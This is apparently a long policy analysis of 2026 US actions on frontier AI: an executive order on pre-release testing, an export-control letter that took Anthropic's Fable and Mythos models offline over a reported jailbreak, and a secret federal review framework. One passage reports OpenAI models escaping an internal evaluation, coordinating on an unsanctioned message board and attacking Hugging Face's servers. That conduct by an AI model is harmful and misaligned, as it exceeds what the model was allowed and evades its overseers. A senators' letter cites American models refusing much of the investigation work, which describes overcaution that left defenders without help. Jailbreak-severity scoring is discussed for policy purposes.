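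Just Security was more worried about what officials and favored companies could do with such a loose framework. The order doesn't define "trusted partner" or limit how long early access may last. Its critique argues that the government and a few developers could keep a powerful model to themselves indefinitely while smaller competitors struggle to catch up. One law firm was already urging companies to approach agencies and position themselves to be selected as partners.

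Access seems unlikely to stay restricted indefinitely while participation is voluntary, because developers make money by selling their models widely. But even a short head start can be valuable. A bank that gets Kestrel two months before its rivals can find and fix flaws in its own systems first, and a security company can build products around the model. Late access also puts foreign governments at a disadvantage. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS notes that Canada, Australia and New Zealand, three of America's closest intelligence allies, got access to Mythos only in the week of the signing.

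CSIS's view and the Just Security critique are partly compatible, because the order requires very little of companies that decline to take part but gives officials wide discretion over those that participate. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute accepted both points. He called the order a step in the right direction but feared that the government could "weaponize" the NSA director's discretion against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

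### The NSA or a civilian agency

The argument for using the NSA is its expertise in how foreign governments break into networks. Even Hickok, who opposes the arrangement, accepts that classification stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. Budd, who wanted CAISI to keep publishing, praised the NSA's skills and asked the administration to let the two organizations work together.

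CAISI, however, had years of experience with these companies' models. Daniel Remler of CNAS called its absence from the list of lead agencies a "mystery". He also thought that putting an intelligence agency in charge could send the wrong message to allies considering American technology. Ropes & Gray warned that foreign developers' own governments may object if the developers hand an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

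The NSA also has interests of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump signed a memorandum on June 5 directing national security agencies to work with industry to give their staff broad access to the most advanced models. An agency that wants to use a model may find it awkward to report that the model is too dangerous to release. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the same body would set the standard and decide which models met it, with no outsider to catch its mistakes, and proposed using federally funded research centers as independent assessors.

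Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, argued that the way to keep testing from turning into licensing is to have a civilian agency do it, mostly in the open (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). The openness probably matters more than the civilian status, since CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which forced two Anthropic models offline ten days after Trump signed the order. Published criteria and results would at least let outsiders see whether officials were treating similar models alike.

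## The export-control order against two Anthropic models

Executive Order 14409 gave no official the power to stop a release. On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead used export law to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a license. The company then took both models offline for everyone. Fable 5, the version for general use, stayed offline for 19 days.

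### The shutdown

Anthropic had released the two models on June 9. In the preceding weeks, it had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told officials the release date several times and that they had not objected. *The Once and Future Fable*, a commentary hostile to the order, collects this and much of the other early reporting.

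The dispute began with Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. On Thursday evening, June 11, Amazon gave the administration a report that its researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning. On Friday Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Lutnick and others held three calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and urged him to withdraw the model. Amodei asked for more time and information. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to a senior White House official.

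That official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged and that the White House had set a 90-minute deadline without giving details of the threat. Anthropic's side says the first demand came at 1 p.m. and the letter at 5:21 p.m., so the company had a little over four hours, still very little time to investigate a security report it had not been shown in detail.

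Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would face criminal and civil penalties if it gave foreign nationals access without a license, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by shutting out Americans too. Lutnick apparently expected this. When Amodei told him that the ban meant the model could not stay available, Lutnick answered "That's the point", according to a reporter's post reproduced on Backlist.

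### How dangerous was the bypass?

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards, that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, presents this account alongside Anthropic's. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the controls.

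In its first statement, Anthropic described the bypass as narrow. It said that in the demonstration it had reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, gave a fuller account. It reported that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had left out. But every model Anthropic tested could write code demonstrating the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could also find the same flaws.

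The law firm Mayer Brown, summarizing press reports, describes a more serious bypass that gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding previously unknown flaws. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, and the government has not published evidence that would settle the matter. Anthropic's account is more specific, and some independent experts agreed with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross that weekend, the Miami Herald reported. CyberScoop described the letter as a call to "Free Fable".

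Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government office with the most experience testing Anthropic's models also thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had supposedly justified the shutdown. But CAISI could no longer publish its findings, so the public has only Anthropic's account of them.

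A second, less clear concern was Chinese access to Mythos. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls about two weeks earlier, after learning that an organization abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had obtained access to the model. Later reports suggested that access by a China-linked group had helped prompt the June order. Hoefer (2026) cautions in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this account had a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the issue. Chinese access would explain a ban on foreigners much better than the jailbreak does, since a jailbreak is equally useful to an American criminal, but it would explain the ban on Mythos better than the ban on Fable.

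Hoefer mainly argues that the two sides were applying different tests. Under what he calls an incremental-risk approach, officials restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something that existing tools do not. Anthropic's defense depends on this test. Under a capability-based approach, a dangerous ability is enough reason to restrict a model, even if other models have it too. Hoefer takes the second approach seriously because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and officials who wait for proof may act too late.

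That argument is stronger for published weights than for a model on Anthropic's own servers, which the company can still switch off. If officials had applied the capability test evenly, they would also have had to restrict GPT-5.5, which stayed online. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to do so. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, questioned whether security was the real motive, given the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already declared a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged such suspicions by publicly celebrating the order. But Commerce lifted it in less than three weeks, which makes it less likely that the order was meant to punish the company.

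Anthropic may have misjudged the situation even if it was right about the flaw. *The Once and Future Fable*, which calls the government's request unjustified, concedes that the company should have taken Fable down while the two sides resolved their disagreement. A developer that asks for binding rules on dangerous models, as Amodei had done that same week, weakens its case by refusing a temporary pause. The counterargument is that if a company pulls a widely used product whenever an official asks, it has accepted a licensing system without any rules.

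### How the models came back

Lutnick eased the ban in a second letter on June 26. He had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The partners, named in a list attached to the letter, were American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give the model to them, their foreign employees or its own foreign staff. On the same day, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government.

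The June 26 permission did not cover Fable 5, the heavily filtered version for the public, so it stayed offline while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, returned. This sequence makes sense if officials cared most about who could use the model, because they could vet a list of infrastructure companies but not hundreds of millions of customers. For four days, nobody could use Mythos 5 unless Commerce had approved their organization, which was effectively a licensing system.

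Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also leads to more refusals of harmless requests during routine programming. Fable had already been set to refuse many requests that were probably harmless.

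Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, quick notice of serious jailbreaks and computing power for government research. It did not describe these promises as conditions for lifting the order, and some extended existing work. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Commerce had obtained closer cooperation than the voluntary order required, though it is unclear how much the shutdown contributed to this.

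As in the joint tests of 2024, nobody had an agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak was. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has begun drafting one. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others can find the technique

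If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score close to zero on the first question. The proposal builds in the incremental-risk approach, which suits developers because a jailbreak looks less serious whenever a competitor's model is just as capable. An official who favored the capability-based approach would probably give the first question less weight.

### The is-informed letter

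The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives BIS, Commerce's export-control office, its authority, and BIS sets out its rules in the Export Administration Regulations. It normally publishes a list of controlled items and the countries for which exporters need a license. New rules of this kind can take months, especially if BIS asks for public comment first.

An is-informed letter is much faster. BIS privately notifies one company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of export, and the requirement takes effect at once. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. They often precede a public rule on the same subject. A typical letter names buyers in one country, whereas Lutnick's covered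 nearly everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, also told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but they do not have to approve is-informed letters. The Commerce Department could therefore cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's models on its own, although an ordinary license application to restore access would have gone to the other three departments as well. Lutnick avoided that process by removing the license requirement instead of granting licenses.

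Kessler denied that the decision was based on a call from Amazon's chief executive. He said officials had relied on their own evaluation of how dangerous it would be for the model to spread. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said that this was the job of another part of Commerce and mentioned CAISI. He did not produce any CAISI assessment from before June 12. Nothing he told the committee shows that Commerce had one, though it may have.

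### The two provisions in the letter

Lutnick cited one section of the statute and one of the regulations. The statutory section, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It fits better than the regulation because a model that can break into computer networks is clearly an emerging technology with security uses. But the section authorizes controls on exports, so it applies here only if using the model counts as an export.

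The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown accepts that Fable's and Mythos's reported hacking abilities give BIS some factual basis for seeing such a risk. But the firm knows of no precedent for using that risk to require a license for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

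Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of section 744.22 odd for the same reason and adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce could answer that an item sold in Canada can be passed on to China, and an online account even more easily than a machine. This argument would justify controls in some friendly countries, but it is harder to see how it applies to a British engineer at Anthropic's own offices.

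### Weights, outputs and access

Export law applies to goods, software and technology. The regulations define technology, roughly, as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Sending a controlled item out of the country is an export. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export." Whether the June order was lawful depends largely on which part of an AI model Commerce was controlling.

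**The weights** fit these rules best. They are information, and sending a copy to a server abroad would be an export in the ordinary sense. Showing them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco would probably be a deemed export. But Fable's users never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have left the public service running and applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that these could include the researchers needed to fix the problem. He thinks such controls would eventually make it very hard for American developers to hire foreign talent.

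Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's **outputs**, the answers it gives, might count as technology. If the regulations already control a piece of attack software, an answer that explains how to build it could be information "necessary" to develop a controlled item. Under this theory, Commerce would not have to prove that the model itself had been transferred, because the user undoubtedly receives the answer.

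The theory's disadvantage is that most of the models' answers have nothing to do with hacking. To justify a total ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point the two sides disagreed about. The letter also fits the theory poorly. *Harvard Law Review* notes that Lutnick restricted the models by name, did not mention individual outputs and did not identify any controlled item that the outputs would help to build.

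Lutnick restricted **access**, which is the hardest of the three to call an export. Users get answers but never see the weights, design or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access isn't one either, because neither reveals the technology.

BIS had taken the same view of cloud computing, where a customer runs software on someone else's machines. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that the industry has relied on since. Remote use of software is not an export under these opinions so long as the customer gets no technology or source code. The opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent his letter. An agency may change its interpretation of a rule, but courts generally expect it to acknowledge the change and give reasons.

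Commerce's best reply is that giving access to a model amounts to releasing the technology if a competitor can use that access to reproduce part of the model. A rival developer can do this through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The new model acquires some of the original's abilities, though the rival never sees the original's weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this.

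*Harvard Law Review* answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a computer converts it into object code that machines can run but people can barely decipher. A skilled engineer can slowly and with difficulty reconstruct something like the source from object code, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. The *Review* argues that if the possibility of such reconstruction doesn't make access to object code a release, it shouldn't make access to a model a release either.

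The comparison is good but covers only part of the order. The object-code exclusion concerns foreigners inside the United States, but sending object code abroad can still be an export of software. For users overseas, Anthropic would have to rely more on the cloud opinions and on the fact that the model itself isn't sent abroad. The distillation argument also has a practical problem. Distillation takes very many queries, so a government worried about it could demand limits on volume or checks on suspicious accounts. The order bans even a single question from a student in Lisbon, which is far broader than the risk requires.

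Under section 734.7, software that a company has made widely available to the public counts as published and falls outside the regulations. *Harvard Law Review* describes this exception as a plausible defense for Anthropic, since so many people could use Fable. But the defense is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's other argument, that answering prompts does not release the model. If that is right, Anthropic has arguably not published Fable. Commerce has the opposite problem, because if answering prompts does release the model, Anthropic had already released Fable worldwide three days before the letter. Mythos 5 would not qualify as published on either view, because only a small group could use it.

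The table shows how the order would treat five cases and how BIS would probably have treated them under its earlier practice, assuming that the model in each case counts as controlled technology.

| Case | June 12 order | Earlier practice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sends a copy of the weights to a data center in Ireland | License needed | Export |
| An Indian citizen on a work visa handles the weights in San Francisco | License needed | Probably a deemed export |
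| A Canadian on a work visa in Boston asks Fable a question | License needed | Probably not a release |
| A French citizen in Paris asks Fable a question | License needed | Probably a cloud service, not an export |
| An American in Ohio asks Fable a question | No license needed | Not an export |

The assumption is open to dispute. Mayer Brown says Commerce had never before treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations list "models" among their examples of technology, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier.

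### Two missing rules

The Biden administration had prepared a more conventional way to control models. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips and added the weights of certain advanced models to the control list as entry 4E091. Because the list was public, companies would have known in advance which models needed a license and for which countries.

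The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". Most commentators describe it as rescinded, though Mayer Brown says only that the administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, Commerce could not readily use the list entry thirteen months later, so Lutnick had to rely on a private letter. The rule would not have solved his main problem, because it covered model weights and not access to the models. The administration that wrote it wanted broad controls on AI but had not claimed that answering a foreigner's prompt was an export.

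On January 12, 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed a bill to close a related gap by 369 votes to 22. Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced American chips could rent time on them through cloud providers. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill, the Remote Access Security Act. He argued that under existing law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items", according to his office. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) also describes this gap and notes that BIS did not consider cloud services to be exports.

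The bill would let Commerce regulate remote access under ECRA, as it already does exports and transfers. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, officials could use this power when a foreign person's use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The Senate referred the bill to the Banking Committee, where it remained in June, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview*.

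Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power it claimed. If ECRA already covered remote access, 369 members would have had little reason to vote to add it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to remove doubt, and one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what both chambers meant in 2018. The bill is stronger evidence when combined with BIS's own opinions, since the agency, the House and the industry had all read the law the same way. If the bill had become law, Commerce would have had a much stronger argument about access, but it would still have needed to explain why models were controlled items and why the ban had to cover every country.

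### The lawsuit and the letter from Congress

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, sued over the order on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington. The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a judge to vacate the order and indicated that it would seek an injunction. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also cited the protection for "informational materials" in IEEPA, a separate emergency-powers statute.

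*Legion LegalTech Corp. v. United States* ended without a ruling on these issues. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms that the company dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

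Commerce used a disputed power, got much of what it wanted and withdrew the order before a judge could examine it. It could do the same again, since a developer that depends on the department's goodwill has good reason to negotiate instead of suing, and a customer's case can become moot once the service returns.

Four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on June 18 with some of the same questions. They were Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu of California and Republicans Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, describes the order as an apparently "significant new application" of export controls. It asks about the order's legal basis, the technical evaluations behind it, how officials had reviewed it and what Anthropic had to do to restore access.

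Kessler's hearing the following month did little to reassure them. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, questioned whether Congress should fund more enforcement before examining the agency's policies. Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more security. When Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked what would make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had tools "to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order.

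That remark changes how a company would read Executive Order 14409's voluntary framework, because the head of BIS had told Congress what might happen to a company that stayed out. It is the clearest official statement supporting the view that the American system is de facto licensing. But it fits Anthropic's case poorly, because Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before the launch and still lost its models.

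### What export controls can do to a release

The is-informed letter worked as an emergency measure. Officials shut down the model about a day after first hearing of a possible danger. They needed no new law, public comment or agreement from other departments, and the threat of prosecution made Anthropic comply the same evening. A government would want to be able to act this fast if a model really could cripple a power grid. Commerce could presumably send the same kind of letter before a launch.

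Export law has no test, deadline or standard of evidence designed for judging whether an AI model is safe, and a private letter gives other developers no rule to follow. Anthropic says it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Mayer Brown suggests a modest improvement within existing law. BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish them under 0Y521, a temporary entry on the control list, so that all developers would face the same rule.

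Export controls restrict foreigners, so the letter stopped Americans from using Fable only because Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality. If it could have, it could have complied while keeping the model available throughout the United States, including to American criminals and to foreign hackers using stolen American identities. Such an order will work less well as a recall as companies get better at checking identity. A future administration that wanted to stop everyone from using a model would need a law that covers releases rather than exports.

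Some allies were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems when they lost access along with everyone else. In his June 5 memorandum to national security agencies, Trump had demanded that no vendor be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that the government then made Anthropic disable a system that friendly governments depended on. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others' technology can be "unplugged overnight".

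In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at Commerce, lists night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption among the technologies for which strict American controls encouraged foreign alternatives. He also thinks loose controls are risky, since widely sold products eventually reach China and Russia. A 19-day interruption is probably too short to create a foreign competitor, but it gives buyers a reason to keep a second supplier. A Chinese model could already reproduce what had alarmed officials.

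Export controls are weakest when a developer publishes a model's weights, which is also the kind of release that is hardest to reverse. The law tends to exempt published material. Section 734.7 excludes widely available software, and the Diffusion Rule made a broad exception for published weights, an exception that *The Open Weight Paradox* criticizes. This is backward from a safety point of view. Anthropic had to switch Fable off because it still controlled access to the model, while a developer that had published the weights of an equally capable model would have been largely beyond Commerce's reach.

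Commerce might do better to act before publication, while the weights are still on the developer's servers and sending them abroad is clearly an export. An order at that stage would face a First Amendment challenge if it stopped an American from publishing code or data. Officials would also have to know about the model in time, and federal law does not require developers to tell them. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The American government has no such chokepoint before a foreign developer releases a model, because the release does not require sending weights out of the United States.

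## The delayed release of GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The White House asked OpenAI to delay the general release of its GPT-5.6 series, and OpenAI agreed. Within the previous two weeks, Commerce had used a formal letter and the threat of prosecution to take Anthropic's models offline. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, 2026, the day Commerce let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again, and to everyone else on July 9.

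### The request to OpenAI

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The White House had earlier stopped Anthropic from widening access to Mythos Preview, but some companies were already using that model.

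On June 24 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Lutnick had signed the letter to Anthropic 12 days earlier, so Altman had good reason to take his wishes seriously. But no one has reported that Lutnick threatened OpenAI, and the source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic shutdown.

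OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirmed that the company had limited the launch at the government's request. OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. The company had agreed to this "short-term step" because it seemed the best way to reach a broad release within weeks, and it wanted a repeatable process for later models. Altman had similarly told staff in a memo that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

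The limit applied to all three models in the series: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI said Terra was competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale. If so, the request held back at least one model that was little better overall than an existing product. Officials may have been concerned about hacking, since OpenAI also reported that all three models got much better at exploiting software flaws when they had more time to reason. Officials have not explained why they included the smaller models.

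### Who chose the partners

According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, about 20 organizations took part in the preview. Accounts differ on how they were chosen. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean it sent officials a list. Axios's source described the partners as government-approved. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, which summarizes reporting by The Information, reports that Altman told staff the administration would approve customers case by case.

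Altman's version is probably the most reliable of the three, because he was telling his own employees how the launch would work, though the public has it only secondhand. It is also the closest to licensing, because officials who approve customers case by case can reject one, while a company that sends officials a list can still sell to whomever it likes. It is not known whether officials rejected any customers.

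### What the government tested

The only reported reason for the request came from a source who told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that the administration wanted to be sure models of this caliber had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's own results partly support the comparison. On ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in the Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities.

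OpenAI also reported using more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The government has published nothing comparable about its own tests. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cites an Axios report that the White House cleared the launch after technical testing and discussions with OpenAI executives. The public does not know which agency ran the tests, what result would have been good enough, or whether OpenAI changed the models during the preview. The classified benchmark that Executive Order 14409 called for was not due until August 1, so officials may have held back GPT-5.6 before agreeing on a threshold.

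The preview lasted 13 days, close to the couple of weeks Altman had forecast. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for 63 days before the public got a model of that class. If the aim was to let defenders repair their software first, 13 days of access for about 20 organizations was very little. The timing better fits another aim reported by The Information, which was to let US intelligence agencies look for threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models.

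### What is known about the framework

The order gave officials until August 1 to design a voluntary framework for future reviews. On August 3 an unnamed White House official said the framework had been "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also cites an official who confirmed this but gave no details of the contents.

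The next day, White House staff went over the document with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. Most of what outsiders know about the document's contents comes from unnamed people briefed on these meetings, who spoke mainly to Axios and the Daily Signal.

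| Question | What officials have confirmed | What sources told reporters | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Only what the order provides | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks | What counts as state of the art or as a national security risk |
| Length of review | Up to 30 days, under the order | 30 days | When the period starts and whether officials can extend it |
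| Reviewers | Only what the order provides | Officials from several parts of the administration | Which ones, and who decides if they disagree |
| Effect of a bad result | Nothing | Nothing | Whether the company has to fix the model or postpone its release |
| Early access | Companies and officials choose "trusted partners", under the order | No names | How they choose, and whether allied governments qualify |
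| Open-weight models | Nothing | Exempt for now, though officials may add them | When, and on what terms |
| Incidents before release | Nothing | No process for reporting them publicly | Whether companies have to tell the government |

The definition of a covered model seems to be the vaguest part of the framework. One source told Axios in September that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean". That may work for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose staff talk to officials regularly, but a smaller developer cannot plan a launch around it. Companies also did not know how to start a review or who would see their models. Some people at the August meeting complained of a lack of guidance, according to Mitchell, while others said the framework was meant to evolve with the technology.

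It is also unclear whom the security rules would restrict. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, that the models would be kept in high-security environments and that detailed logs would record who used them. In a court filing, the nonprofit Protect Democracy took "employees" to mean the developer's employees. If that reading is right, a developer might have to stop much of its internal use of a new model for a month, a far heavier burden than lending a copy to testers. But the order directed officials to set rules on insider risk and confidentiality for the government's own access, so the limits may apply to government employees instead.

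### Models that the framework would miss

At the August 4 meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing at that stage makes the results more useful, because testers see nearly the same version customers will get. It also gives the company less time to fix the problems testers find, and leaves out models still in internal use.

That July, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Mitchell reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by two OpenAI models between July 9 and July 13. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research later found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Anthropic later confirmed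 three similar incidents with its own models, according to Forlini. Because the Hugging Face attack happened during internal use, a review just before release could have prevented it only if the models had already been through that review.

The exemption for open-weight models is harder to defend, because nobody can recall those models after release. Few companies are likely to give away an expensive model to avoid a voluntary 30-day test, but the framework does not address companies that planned to publish the weights anyway. It reportedly also rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release, which matters little because such restrictions would seldom work.

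Nvidia, a major American developer of open-weight models, had staff at the meetings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the week before. Reporters have not shown that he asked for the exemption. Officials told companies that open models might be included later.

The framework does not cover Chinese developers. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, who had earlier analyzed the Anthropic dispute, said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for the leading Chinese open models. A person familiar with the discussions said it depended on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which did not matter to China. That desire might also explain why American companies would take part in a program they could legally ignore.

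### The reasons for secrecy

The order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process, so many observers had expected the framework to be public. Asked about this on August 3, the White House official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Mitchell's sources said the framework was also withheld for national security reasons and because it was still changing.

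Neither reason justifies withholding the whole document. Officials could publish each version with a date, as agencies do with other guidance, and leave out the classified threshold. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had doubted that the government could review models quickly enough, thought there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide "how the program works". Semafor reported that the administration had even told companies it would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework.

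Officials did not let the invited companies scan or photograph the final text, Axios reported, so the companies have been relying largely on memory. If a company and an official later disagree about what the framework requires, only the official can check the text. Industry figures told Semafor that companies left out of the meeting might not opt in because they know too little about the terms.

According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was also unclear whether any allied governments could qualify as trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. Conner asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing their models with other governments. This matters in practice for Britain because its AI Security Institute depends on access to models before release.

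### Congress and the courts ask for the text

Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, wrote to six senior officials on August 3. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), they asked nine questions and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days. The senators wanted to know what standards officials used to restrict a model, which agencies made the decision and how a company could present evidence or appeal. They also asked what legal authority officials relied on when they told a company to modify a model, including informally and under threat of export controls.

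The senators mainly argued that customers would turn to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without notice. They pointed out that the stock price of a Chinese lab on the US trade blacklist had roughly doubled after the Anthropic shutdown, and that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because American models refused to help with much of the work. The Hugging Face example is stronger evidence, since many things can move a stock price. But the refusals came from safeguards that companies put on their models, and the senators' explanation that American labs were "overcorrecting" under government pressure is only a possibility.

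Twenty-eight organizations wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation organized the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the other signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some passages, but warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and leave Congress to write a law without seeing the existing rules.

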